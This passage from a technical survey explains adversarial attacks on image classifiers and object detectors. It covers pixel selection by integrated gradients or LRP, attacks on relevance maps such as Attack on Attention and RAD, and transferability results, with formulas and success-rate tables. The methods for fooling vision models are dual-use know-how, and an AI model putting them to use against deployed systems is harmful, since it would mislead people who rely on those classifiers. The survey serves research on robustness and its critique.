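2. Make a strong change to each one separately and record the probability of the correct class.
3. Alter the few pixels that lowered this probability most.
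4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat the test with pixels close to the ones just altered.

On ImageNet, the search altered about 0.5% of the pixels on average. More than 23% of the altered pixels were in the top 10% by gradient size, compared with an expected 10% for random pixels. The search therefore selected sensitive pixels more often than chance without computing a gradient, but most of the pixels it altered were outside the top 10%.

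The same researchers also changed single pixels chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, at their strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried changed the label, but the new values were far outside the valid range. The choice of pixel hardly matters when the size of the change has no limit.

Within the legal range, an attack's success depends heavily on which pixel is changed. The 2017 one-pixel attack searches for a position and a colour together using differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and improves a set of candidate solutions. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, ran it on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded on 33% with a ResNet and on 59% with LeNet, a much smaller network. They then repeated each successful change at another pixel of the same original image. At a random pixel it worked only 3.1% of the time on the ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet, but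 at an adjacent pixel it worked 31.3% and 33.1% of the time.

Vargas and Su explain the result by noting that each convolutional neuron takes input from a patch of pixels, so neighbouring pixels feed many of the same neurons. A map that misses the best pixel by one position could therefore still be useful. The test somewhat overstates the importance of position, because it reuses a colour change found for the original pixel. A new search might have found a colour that worked at the random pixel.

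### Integrated gradients as the ranking

Two later attacks, LP-BFGS and DDSA, follow the two-step design closely. Both rank pixels by integrated gradients, not by LRP. For an image x, a reference image x̄ and a class score F, this method gives pixel i the relevance

IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα.

As α rises from 0 to 1, the reference gradually turns into the image. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the factor in front is how much the pixel's value changes. The relevances add up to F(x) − F(x̄). In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a series of intermediate images.

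In the linear example, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a black reference gives the contributions (2, 0.5, −0.5). In a ReLU network without biases, the result equals gradient × input, as it does for Taylor decomposition from a blank image, and so it also equals LRP with the basic rule. Most real networks have biases, so the methods give different maps.

### LP-BFGS: optimising a few colour values

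Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, rank an image's colour values by integrated gradients for the correct class and perturb only the K highest. They count each of a pixel's three colour values as a separate "pixel", so 100 of these could lie in as few as 34 actual pixels. Unlike the Jacobian attack, theirs computes the attribution map only once.

The second step uses BFGS, an optimisation method that estimates how the gradient changes from point to point and uses this to choose better updates. The estimate requires a table with one entry for every pair of variables. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, the full table would take 144 gigabytes. With 100 variables it has only 10,000 entries, so restricting the attack to a few colour values makes BFGS practical.

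Zhang and colleagues tested the ranking on a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. They ran the same attacks on the highest-scoring, randomly chosen and lowest-scoring colour values, with the following success rates.

| Attack | Choice of colour values | 40 values | 400 values | 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-BFGS | Highest-scoring | 24.5% | 89.3% | 97.6% |
| LP-BFGS | Random | 9.1% | 63.8% | 94.7% |
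| LP-BFGS | Lowest-scoring | 5.4% | 39.4% | 69.1% |
| FGSM | Highest-scoring | 11.6% | 44.2% | 59.0% |
| FGSM | Random | 5.2% | 24.5% | 39.3% |

The ranking clearly beats random choice when the attack can change only a few values. With 40 values, LP-BFGS succeeds nearly three times as often using the ranking as it does using random choice. With 1,000 values, about half a per cent of the image, the lead shrinks to three percentage points. A good ranking also allows smaller changes. When Zhang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 1,000 values, the average L2 size of the change was 1.86 for the highest-scoring values and 3.64 for random ones.

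The method used to alter the values can matter more than the ranking. LP-BFGS succeeds more often with 400 random values than FGSM does with the 400 highest-scoring ones. Much of this advantage comes from taking many steps instead of one, since Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also takes many steps, reached a 96.2% success rate on the 1,000 highest-scoring values in about a quarter of the time LP-BFGS took.

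Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with a plain gradient map, so their results show that ranking pixels by integrated gradients is better than not ranking them, but not that it is the best ranking. They left the Jacobian attack out of their ImageNet tests because it searches all pairs of candidates, about 19 billion for an image with 196,608 colour values.

### DDSA: a mask for faint changes

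*DDSA* (Hu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for testing classifiers that process long streams of images, such as those from a search-and-rescue drone. The attack first selects images by the importance of the predicted class and the network's certainty. For each selected image, it computes integrated gradients from a blank reference and builds a mask from the highest-scoring pixels. It then changes only the pixels inside the mask, using either FGSM or projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller gradient steps and keeps the total change within the budget.

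The table shows attack success rates against ResNet-18 networks as the mask shrinks. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The number after PGD is the number of steps.

| Images | Attack | All pixels | Top 80% | Top 60% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 84.36% | 83.21% | 80.88% | 76.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 98.77% | 98.29% | 96.82% | 93.96% |
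| CIFAR-10 | PGD-60 | 99.87% | 99.77% | 99.51% | 98.64% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 78.52% | 78.36% | 78.14% | 76.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD-60 | 89.11% | 87.88% | 85.89% | 83.11% |

On CIFAR-10, leaving out 60% of the pixels weakens FGSM by 8.3 percentage points but 60-step PGD by only 1.2. The longer attack can make up for most of the lost pixels by using the remaining ones better. On Fashion-MNIST, leaving out pixels weakens PGD more than FGSM.

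In one example, the attack altered only the selected pixels in a photograph of a train and changed the network's label from "train" (96.81% confidence) to "person" (97.06% confidence).

The high success rates alone are weak evidence for the ranking, because the top 40% of a CIFAR-10 image is about 410 pixels, and an attack on 410 random pixels might also succeed often. Hu and colleagues therefore compared their masks with random ones, and found that attacks using their masks raised the classifier's loss more at every mask size. They report this comparison as loss, not success rates, so it doesn't show how many more labels the attack changes when it uses the ranking.

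Ranking pixels by absolute gradient is simpler and might work better still. If the loss is roughly linear over such small steps, FGSM raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients inside the mask. The best mask of a given size therefore contains the pixels with the largest absolute gradients, which FGSM has to compute anyway. In the linear example with ε = 0.1, changing only the first pixel, which integrated gradients ranks highest, lowers the score by 0.2, while changing only the second, which has the largest absolute gradient, lowers it by 0.5. Hu and colleagues did not test a gradient mask.

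Integrated gradients needs several extra backward passes per image, so the map does not make the attack faster either. DDSA's time savings of 80% to 97% come from skipping the images it rates as unimportant.

### Superpixels for attackers without the weights

Integrated gradients requires the network's weights, but *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) builds its map from the network's outputs alone. It divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour, and submits copies to the network with random sets of superpixels hidden. A superpixel scores highly if the network's average confidence in the original class is high across the copies that leave it visible.

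The untargeted attack gives each superpixel a share of the budget in proportion to its score and changes all pixels within it by the same amount. It works through the superpixels in small groups until the label changes. If the label doesn't change, it makes stronger changes to the top 5%. The targeted version takes its changes from the differences between the picture and images of the target class.

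In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3, the untargeted attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those for the map. SimBA, which tries changes in random directions, succeeded 99.0% of the time but needed 1,433 queries. Three earlier superpixel attacks succeeded on 67.4% to 87.5% of the images.

The targeted attack worked 65.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for BABIES-DCT, the most successful alternative. But the targeted attack made much smaller changes, with an average L2 size of 0.48 compared with 12. One reason for its lower success rate may be that the map explains the original class.

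Ho and colleagues did not run their attack on randomly chosen superpixels. The low number of queries may therefore be due to the map, to changing whole regions at once, or to both.

### Letting the attack choose its own pixels

An attack can also choose the pixels without a map, while it optimises the change. Trying every set of pixels is impossible, since there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten from an MNIST image. Finding the smallest set that changes the label is NP-hard, so practical attacks approximate it.

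Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, introduce such an attack under the name ATOS. It minimises the loss for the wrong label plus a penalty for each pixel it changes:

penalty = 1 − exp(−‖δ‖² / 2σ²).

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change to the pixel, measured across its three colour values. The attack starts with a large σ and reduces it in stages. At σ = 0.1, a change of size 0.05 has a penalty of 0.12, while a change of 0.5 has a penalty of almost 1. At σ = 0.01, both penalties are almost 1. Faint changes are then penalised about as much as strong ones, so the attack removes the faint changes that contribute little and concentrates on a few pixels.

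ATOS succeeded on every image. In untargeted attacks, it changed an average of 6 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network and 98 pixels, or about 0.2% of the image, on an ImageNet ResNet-152. A version of PGD that keeps only the strongest changes needed 7 and 393 pixels, respectively. When the target was the class the ResNet ranked least likely, ATOS needed 396 pixels and the PGD version needed 2,496. In untargeted attacks on a small vision transformer, however, ATOS changed 211 pixels, more than the PGD version's 170 and the 142 changed by a third method, which had a success rate of 99.9%.

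These results suggest that direct optimisation needs fewer changes than an attack that follows a ranking computed in advance. The version of ATOS that counts colour values separately changed an average of 141 values on the ResNet-152, whereas LP-BFGS, with a limit of 400 values, failed on about a tenth of the images. However, the two studies used different networks, and ATOS can change more values in difficult images, while LP-BFGS has the same limit for every image.

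*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests more directly what a ranking adds. Its attack, GRS, starts with a fixed number of random pixels and repeatedly swaps some for others. It is more likely to pick pixels that the gradient ranks highly, and it sets each new colour value to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign. It keeps a swap only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

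GRS ranks new pixels by the fall that the gradient predicts if each is changed to its most damaging legal colour. In the linear example, this gives the last column of the table, (2, 0.5, 0.5), so the ranking suits a budget that limits only the number of pixels. But midway through a search on five ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.06 to 0.12. On two of these networks, changing the pixels ranked in the top 0.1% helped the correct class on average. A complete change of colour is often too large for the gradient to predict its effect.

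The next table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of images that survive the attack when one part of GRS or a close variant is removed. The tests cover five combinations of CIFAR-10 network and pixel budget, with up to 10,000 steps per image.

| Change to the attack | Extra images that survive |
|---|---|
| Choose pixels to add and remove at random | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Give new pixels random extreme colours | 0.9 to 2.5 |
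| Keep every swap, even if it helps the correct class | 11.5 to 29.2 |

With this many steps, the ranking makes only a small difference, because a random search also finds good pixels eventually. Checking the effect of each swap matters far more. The gradient is more useful early on. In the first 100 steps on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, proposals that used the gradient to choose both position and colour were 2.9 to 10.8 times as likely to succeed as random ones.

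An attack that follows a fixed pixel ranking can do worse than one that picks pixels at random. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that takes the order of the pixels from a surrogate model and uses queries to choose each change. Like the original pixel-flipping test, it never revises that order as the image changes. The attack achieves high success rates with changes that are hard to see. But when *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it on the nine robust networks with a limit of 20 pixels, it left 48% to 69% of the images correctly classified. Sparse-RS, which picks pixels at random but keeps only the swaps that help, left 6% to 18%, and GRS left 3% to 12%.

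A fixed order can also limit attacks that start from an image that already fools the network and restore as many pixels as possible. According to *RLGPA* (2026), the best order and the best number of pixels to restore at once can change during the attack, so its method uses reinforcement learning to keep adjusting both.

A ranking is therefore most useful to an attacker who must choose a few pixels in advance or can take only a few steps. It helps little if the attacker can test thousands of changes.

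### Choosing the pixels with LRP

Few attacks use LRP for the first step. Researchers have used it to guide attacks on classifiers that decide in several stages. Other attacks have a different design and include a relevance map in the loss they optimise. *CHALLENGER* (2022) uses a similar two-step design for training. It computes relevances with LRP's epsilon rule, alters the inputs according to these scores and trains the network on the altered inputs.

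None of the comparisons above includes an LRP map, so we can't tell from them whether LRP would choose better pixels than integrated gradients or the gradient. LRP's basic rule gives the same map as integrated gradients in a ReLU network without biases, so the LP-BFGS results are a reasonable guide to how that rule would perform. The other rules could do better or worse. The epsilon rule beat sensitivity in Samek and colleagues' tests on photographs, which makes it a plausible choice for an attacker who can repaint a few regions completely. The gradient is the natural first choice for faint changes.

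## Adversarial attacks that change the relevance map itself

An attacker can try to change the relevance map itself instead of using it to choose which pixels to alter. LRP computes each pixel's relevance from the network's weights and activations, so relevance is a function of the image and has a gradient. The attacker follows this gradient to shift relevance away from the correct class, recomputes the map, and repeats until the label changes.

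Attacks on the relevance map are meant to fool networks the attacker has never seen. They are unnecessary when the attacker has the network's weights, because ordinary gradient attacks then succeed on nearly every image. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, observed that networks with different architectures produce similar maps for the same photograph. If the networks rely on the same parts of the picture, shifting a surrogate model's relevance away from those parts may mislead the others too.

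### The gradient of a relevance map

In the three-pixel network from the earlier sections, the z⁺ rule divides the score of the image (1, 2, 1) into relevances of (2, 2, 0). Near this image, the relevance of the first pixel is

R₁ = f · 2x₁ / (2x₁ + x₂), with f = 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃.

The second pixel receives the rest of the score. Differentiating gives the following gradients.

| Quantity | Value | Gradient |
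|---|---|---|
| Relevance of pixel 1 | 2 | (3.5, 0, −1.5) |
| Relevance of pixel 2 | 2 | (1.5, 1, −1.5) |
| Relevance of pixel 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Score | 4 | (5, 1, −3) |

An attacker who changes the image to reduce the first pixel's relevance reaches the decision boundary after a change with an L2 size of 0.69. Reducing the score directly requires a change of 0.68, so using the relevance map gives the attacker no advantage on this network.

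The first three gradients add up to the fourth because the relevances add up to the score. So if a rule conserves relevance, lowering the total relevance is the same attack as lowering the logit. An attack on the map differs from an attack on the logit only if its loss depends on how the relevance is distributed over the pixels.

### Attack on Attention

Chen and colleagues call their method Attack on Attention. Their "attention heat map" is a relevance map, unrelated to the attention layers of transformers. They compute the map with SGLRP because this method separates the target class well from the others.

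Let h(x, c) be the map of image x for class c, let t be the correct class and s the strongest rival, and let ‖·‖₁ be the sum of absolute values. The researchers tried four losses, each of which the attack minimises:

- **Suppress:** ‖h(x, t)‖₁. This shrinks the map for the correct class.
- **Distract:** the negative of the L1 distance between the current map for the correct class and the original one, after dividing each map by its largest value. This moves the relevance elsewhere, whether or not it shrinks.
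- **Boundary:** ‖h(x, t)‖₁ − ‖h(x, s)‖₁. This makes the rival's map larger than the correct class's map.
- **Log-boundary:** log ‖h(x, t)‖₁ − log ‖h(x, s)‖₁. This compares the two sizes by their ratio.

The distract loss needs a small initial change to the image. For the unaltered image, the two maps are identical, so the loss gives no direction for the first step.

The final version combines the log-boundary loss with the cross-entropy J, the ordinary training loss that PGD raises:

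L = log ‖h(x, t)‖₁ − log ‖h(x, s)‖₁ − 1000 · J.

To compare the losses, Chen and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 and tested the altered images on other networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in five batches of 200, excluding any the victim network already misclassified. No pixel value could change by more than 25.5 of the 255 brightness steps, and each attack stopped once the root mean square change exceeded 7 steps, usually after about ten iterations. With every loss, the ResNet50 misclassified almost all the altered images. The table shows the percentage that other networks then misclassified.

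| Loss | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | InceptionV3 | NASNetLarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 66.6 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| PGD | 67.8 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 38.7 | 28.4 |
| Suppress | 66.8 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 43.9 | 33.0 |
| Distract | 67.1 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 31.0 |
| Boundary | 50.2 | 49.8 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 21.7 |
| Log-boundary | 74.9 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 36.3 |
| Full loss | 78.7 | 64.9 | 63.9 | 53.3 | 41.0 |

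The full loss beats PGD by about 11 percentage points on DenseNet121 and VGG19, and by 17 on ResNet152. The plain boundary loss uses the same two maps as the log-boundary loss but does worse than PGD on every network, so attacking a relevance map is evidently not enough to make an attack transfer.

### What the size of the map measures

Three of the four losses use the map's total size, which depends on SGLRP's starting values. These are p_t(1 − p_t) for class t and −p_t p_k for every other class k. The z⁺ and z^B rules pass these values down in non-negative shares and conserve their total.

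Let M_k be the map that results from starting with 1 at class k and 0 elsewhere. It has no negative values and sums to 1. Because the rules are linear in the starting values, the SGLRP map before clipping is

p_t(1 − p_t) · (M_t − M_rest),

where M_rest is the average of the rivals' maps, weighted by their probabilities. SGLRP then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a map with the size

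‖h(x, t)‖₁ = p_t(1 − p_t) · D_t.

D_t is the sum of the positive values of M_t − M_rest. It is 0 if the class and its rivals have identical maps and 1 if their maps do not overlap. The size is therefore a function of the class probability multiplied by a factor that measures how much the maps differ.

The next table shows what each loss would be if D were 1 for both classes, so that only the probabilities mattered. A third class has the remaining probability.

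| Correct class | Strongest rival | Suppress | Boundary | Log-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.043 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.240 | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.228 | −0.013 | −0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.048 | −0.043 | −0.64 |

The probability factor in the suppress loss initially rises, from 0.090 to 0.240, as the probability of the correct label falls from 0.90 to 0.60. An attacker who minimised this factor alone would therefore make the network more confident in the correct label. The attack still succeeded, so either the factor D or some detail of the code must have outweighed this effect.

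The two boundary losses fall as the rival overtakes the correct class, which is what the attacker wants. But they also fall between the second row and the first, where the correct class gains probability at the expense of the third class. The reason is that

p_t(1 − p_t) − p_s(1 − p_s) = (p_t − p_s)(1 − p_t − p_s).

The last factor is the probability of all the remaining classes, and the boundary loss can shrink just because this probability shrinks. With only two classes, this probability is always zero and D_t equals D_s, so both boundary losses are zero for every image and cannot guide an attack.

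The log-boundary loss can be split into three parts:

(z_t − z_s) + log((1 − p_t)/(1 − p_s)) + log(D_t/D_s).

The first part is the difference between the two logits. Carlini and Wagner's loss optimizes this difference directly, without a map, and transfers no better than PGD. The second part counteracts the first while the correct class scores higher. The probabilities therefore do not obviously explain the log-boundary loss's advantage of 7 to 12 points over PGD. The third part, the difference between the maps, is a plausible source.

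The distract loss gives cleaner evidence because dividing each map by its largest value cancels the factor p_t(1 − p_t) and leaves the pattern of the relevance. That pattern still depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The distract loss beat PGD by 2.3 to 8.7 points on six of the seven networks that Chen and colleagues tested, and was about level with it on DenseNet121. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between batches, which was typically 2 to 5 points, but most of them favor the distract loss.

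A different gradient path could also explain the result. Differentiating a relevance map involves the propagation rules as well as the network, so the gradient at the image changes even if the map's location is unimportant. The experiment does not separate this effect from a real shift in what the networks rely on. Attacking the map of a randomly chosen class would be one way to test this explanation.

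The factor of 1,000 on the cross-entropy term makes the full loss harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues chose it so that the two terms would vary by similar amounts across images. Cross-entropy is close to zero for a confidently classified photograph but grows quickly during an attack. When the probability of the correct class has fallen to 0.5, the cross-entropy term is already −693, while the probability part of the log-boundary loss is usually no more than a few units. Unless the maps change very steeply, the later steps therefore mostly follow cross-entropy.

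### DAmageNet

The choice of surrogate model can matter more than the choice of loss. PGD images made on VGG19 fooled DenseNet121 87.1% of the time, more often than Attack on Attention images made on ResNet50. Attack on Attention images made on VGG19 fooled it 91.4% of the time.

Averaging the gradient over darker copies of the image (scale invariance) also helped both attacks. For attacks transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121, it raised PGD from 67.8% to 81.2% and Attack on Attention from 78.4% to 90.5% (the 78.4% comes from a repeat of the earlier test). The gains from the map and the averaging are therefore largely additive.

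Chen and colleagues used this combination on VGG19 to alter all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They published the altered images as DAmageNet, a dataset for testing robustness without an attack program or queries. The images differ from the originals by a root mean square of 7.23 brightness steps, and people can still recognise the objects.

| Network | Error on ImageNet | Error on DAmageNet |
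|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (the surrogate) | 38.6% | 99.99% |
| DenseNet121 | 26.9% | 96.1% |
| ResNet50 | 36.7% | 93.9% |
| NASNetLarge | 17.8% | 86.3% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ensemble adversarial training | 20.4% | 70.7% |
| ResNeXt101 with denoising blocks | 32.2% | 35.4% |

All 13 undefended networks had error rates above 85%. Compressing the images or removing noise from them before classification lowered these rates by only a few percentage points. Five adversarially trained Inception networks still misclassified 71% to 82% of the images.

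The last row is an important exception. The ResNeXt101 network contains blocks that remove noise from its intermediate features, and DAmageNet raised its error by only 3.2 points. When both attacks were generated from ResNet50 with scale invariance, the map-based attack fooled this network 18.7% of the time and PGD 18.2%. If the map-based attack exploited a weakness common to all networks that rely on the same objects, it should have fooled this network more often. The results fit better with a weakness common to conventionally trained networks of that period.

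In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation Generated by Attacking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) also applied the idea to universal perturbations, where a single pattern has to fool a network on many different images. They made the pattern by attacking LRP maps.

### Attacking object detectors

Object detectors are harder to attack through a surrogate model because they vary more in design and produce many outputs at once. In their Relevance Attack on Detectors (RAD), Chen and colleagues compute one map for several bounding boxes, the rectangles with which a detector marks objects. T is the set of m outputs under attack, and y_n is the probability at output n. The starting values are

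R_n = y_n(1 − y_n) if n is in T, and R_n = −(y_n / m) · Σ_T y_t otherwise.

Suppose the attack covers a "cat" box with a probability of 0.9 and a "dog" box with 0.6, and the two rival outputs have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. The cat and dog outputs start with 0.09 and 0.24, and the rivals with −0.075 and −0.30. These starting values add up to −0.045, whereas a classifier's cancel exactly.

Clipping the negative values matters because the loss as printed is the relevance map itself, and standard software differentiates a map by summing its values. If the negative values stay in the map, conservation makes this sum equal to the total of the starting values, so the attack depends only on the detector's outputs. If they are clipped first, as in SGLRP, the attack also depends on where the relevance is located.

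The attack covers the 20 most confident outputs. A detector reports the size, position and class of each box, and the researchers tried attacking each of these separately. Attacking the class transferred best, which they attribute to most detectors being built on a pretrained classifier.

They made the altered images using the detector YOLOv3, in ten iterations that changed no pixel value by more than 16 brightness levels (the L∞ limit), and tested them on eight other detectors. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects. DAG is an earlier attack that targets a detector's predictions directly.

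| Detector | No attack | Random noise | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (the surrogate) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 |

In one picture of a desk, five unseen detectors missed the laptop, keyboard and mouse, and four of them reported a bed that was not there. Chen and colleagues say the attack more than halved the mAP of all eight unseen detectors, but their figures show this for only six. EfficientDet, the best of the eight, lost about a third of its mAP.

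RAD's lead over DAG comes partly from scale invariance. On the unseen detectors, mAP under RAD is 5.6 to 7.2 points lower than under DAG when RAD uses scale invariance, and 0.7 to 3.0 points lower when it doesn't. The comparison lists DAG without scale invariance, so the smaller gap is the fairer estimate of what the relevance map contributes.

The altered images also disrupt instance segmentation, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Images generated using Mask R-CNN lowered the segmentation mAP of two unseen networks from 39.4 to 11.1 and from 40.8 to 11.8. The researchers published 10,000 altered images as a test set, half for detection and half for segmentation.

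### A coarse-to-fine classifier

A coarse-to-fine classifier sorts an image first into a broad category and then into a specific class. Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, built one from VGG-16 networks for 393 ImageNet classes in eight categories, such as "bird", "vehicle" and "clothes". The first stage is 96% accurate, and the second-stage classifiers are between 78% and 90% accurate.

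Their attack can target either stage. The coarse attack changes the category. The fine attack has to change the specific class without changing the category, for example from "bunting" to "jay" within "bird". Both target the second-ranked class and update that target as the image changes.

The loss uses the positive and negative relevances of both classes. If R⁺ and R⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a map, it is

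L = ‖R_t⁺‖₁ − ‖R_s⁺‖₁ − ‖R_t⁻‖₁ + ‖R_s⁻‖₁.

The aim is to weaken the evidence for the current class t, strengthen the evidence against it, and do the opposite for the rival s. Heidarizadeh and colleagues tested the coarse attack on 1,000 images and compared it with PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. In the table, the limit is the largest change allowed to any value, measured in brightness steps, and the L2 columns give the size of the change relative to that of the image.

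| Attack | Coarse label changed | L2 change, coarse | Fine label changed | L2 change, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attack, limit 10 | 87.1% | 2.9% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| LRP attack, limit 20 | 92.5% | 3.2% | 100% | 1.5% |
| LRP attack, limit 40 | 99.3% | 4.1% | 100% | 1.5% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.45% | 100% | 0.20% |
| PGD | 100% | 2.6% | 95.7% | 0.78% |

DeepFool changed every label with an L2 change between one-sixth and one-ninth as large as that of the attack by Heidarizadeh and colleagues. They say their attack gives clearer explanations, because it concentrates its changes on important parts of the picture while DeepFool scatters them, but they do not claim it is stronger. In one photograph of a car, relevance moves from the car to the person inside as the label changes from "vehicle" to "clothes". They also report a trade-off, with larger changes producing clearer maps.

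The printed formulas do not support this account. The method starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and uses the z⁺ rule, with the z^B rule in the first layer. As with SGLRP's component maps, the result has no negative values and sums to 1 for every class, as long as the pixels stay within their legal range and every neuron with relevance has a positive contribution to divide it by. The loss is then

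L = 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0

for every image. Its gradient is zero, and the attack cannot take a single step.

The attack did change labels, and the published example maps contain negative relevance, so the code must differ from the formulas. It may start from the logit, or its treatment of biases may break conservation. Neither change would make the loss depend on where the relevance lies. For any map at all, the sum of the positive values minus the size of the negative ones is just the total, so the loss always reduces to

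L = Σ_p R_t,p − Σ_p R_s,p.

If the rules conserve relevance and start from the logits, this loss equals z_t − z_s, the same logit difference that Carlini and Wagner attack. Moving relevance from the car's wheels to its doors leaves the loss unchanged. Any movement of relevance towards the person is therefore a side effect of changing the label. Squaring the relevances before summing them would make the loss depend on how they are distributed.

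The evidence that these attacks give clearer explanations is also limited. It consists mainly of maps for two example photographs, with no test of whether people learn more from these attacks than from others.

### Do shared maps explain transfer?

The argument for these attacks is that different networks have similar relevance maps, but similar maps don't necessarily mean the networks share a weakness. Chen and colleagues themselves describe relevance maps as depending on the data and not on the model. SGLRP uses the z⁺ rule, which loses most of its information about the upper layers in deep networks. Two networks could therefore produce similar outlines of a dog even if they use the outline differently.

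The maps also have to stay similar during the attack. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) examined Grad-CAM maps of images altered by several existing attacks. They found that the maps of the surrogate model and the target network no longer matched, and suggested that this limits transfer. Their attack, BSR, does not include a map in its loss. It cuts the image into four blocks, shuffles and rotates them, and averages the gradient over 20 such copies. The surrogate's map differs from copy to copy, so the resulting change has to work for many maps.

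Later comparisons show that PGD is a weak baseline for transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The untargeted attacks had an L∞ limit of 16/255 and usually ran for ten steps. The table gives average success rates over ResNet-50 itself, seven other networks and five defences.

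| Attack | Method | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Repeated small steps along the gradient's sign | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum from earlier steps | 38.3% |
| MIG | Replaces the gradient with integrated gradients | 47.9% |
| MuMoDIG | Uses integrated gradients from several references | 65.2% |
| BFA | Attacks weighted features inside the network | about 71% |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 74.0% |
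| OPS | Combines many transformations with random changes | 91.2% |

I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random starting point, and it transfers worst of all the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. Adding momentum alone improves transfer by more than 10 points. The benchmark's table of attacks with alternative losses includes one that targets Grad-CAM maps but leaves out Attack on Attention, so there is no direct comparison between Attack on Attention and the newer methods.

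MIG and MuMoDIG use the values of an attribution map as the direction in which to change the image, rather than trying to change the map itself. MIG beats MI-FGSM by almost 10 points. Using attributions takes more gradient computations per step, so part of the improvement may come from averaging. The same applies to several other attacks in the table, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradient computations per step.

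Wang and colleagues warn that many published attacks look good only because their inventors compared them with weak or unsuitable baselines. This concern also applies to Attack on Attention, because PGD with scale invariance matches or beats the attack's plain version on most of the networks tested.

In *RaPA*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of poor transfer that does not involve maps. They suggest that an attack that depends on only a few of the surrogate's weights is likely to fail on a network with different ones. They studied targeted attacks, which transfer much less often than untargeted ones, and used a second-order Taylor term to estimate how much the attack on each image depended on each weight. Removing the most important 0.5% of the weights reduced the success of seven earlier attacks on the surrogate from about 98% to between 16% and 51%, while removing the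 least important 0.5% hardly affected them.

They address this by setting a random share of the weights in the surrogate's linear and normalisation layers to zero at every step (5% for ResNet-50), leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack made five vision transformers and the image-text model CLIP choose the target class in 45.0% of attempts on average, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method. Combining it with a specially trained surrogate raised the rate to 58.3%.

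Shared maps could still play a role despite this result, because an attack could avoid depending on a few weights by disrupting the object that all the networks use. But randomly removing weights requires neither a relevance map nor a second derivative through LRP's rules. An attacker who only wants to fool an unseen network now has simpler options with stronger evidence.

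## Detecting attacks with relevance maps, and falsifying the maps

An attack that changes the label a network gives an image usually also changes the relevance map, even if the attacker never looked at the map. Some defences use this side effect to detect altered images. But an attacker can also deliberately change the map without changing the label.

### How attacks disturb the map

*Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares maps before and after two attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. One attack changes a few pixels strongly, like the one-pixel attack, and the other is PGD. The maps were made with guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, not LRP.

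After the pixel attack, the guided-backpropagation map for the new label concentrated on the changed pixels, while the map for the correct class hardly changed. PGD spread out the high scores for both classes. But in the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, the highlighted region stayed roughly in place after PGD, so a user who saw only that map would notice little. Kotyan and Vargas based these observations on example images and did not measure the changes.

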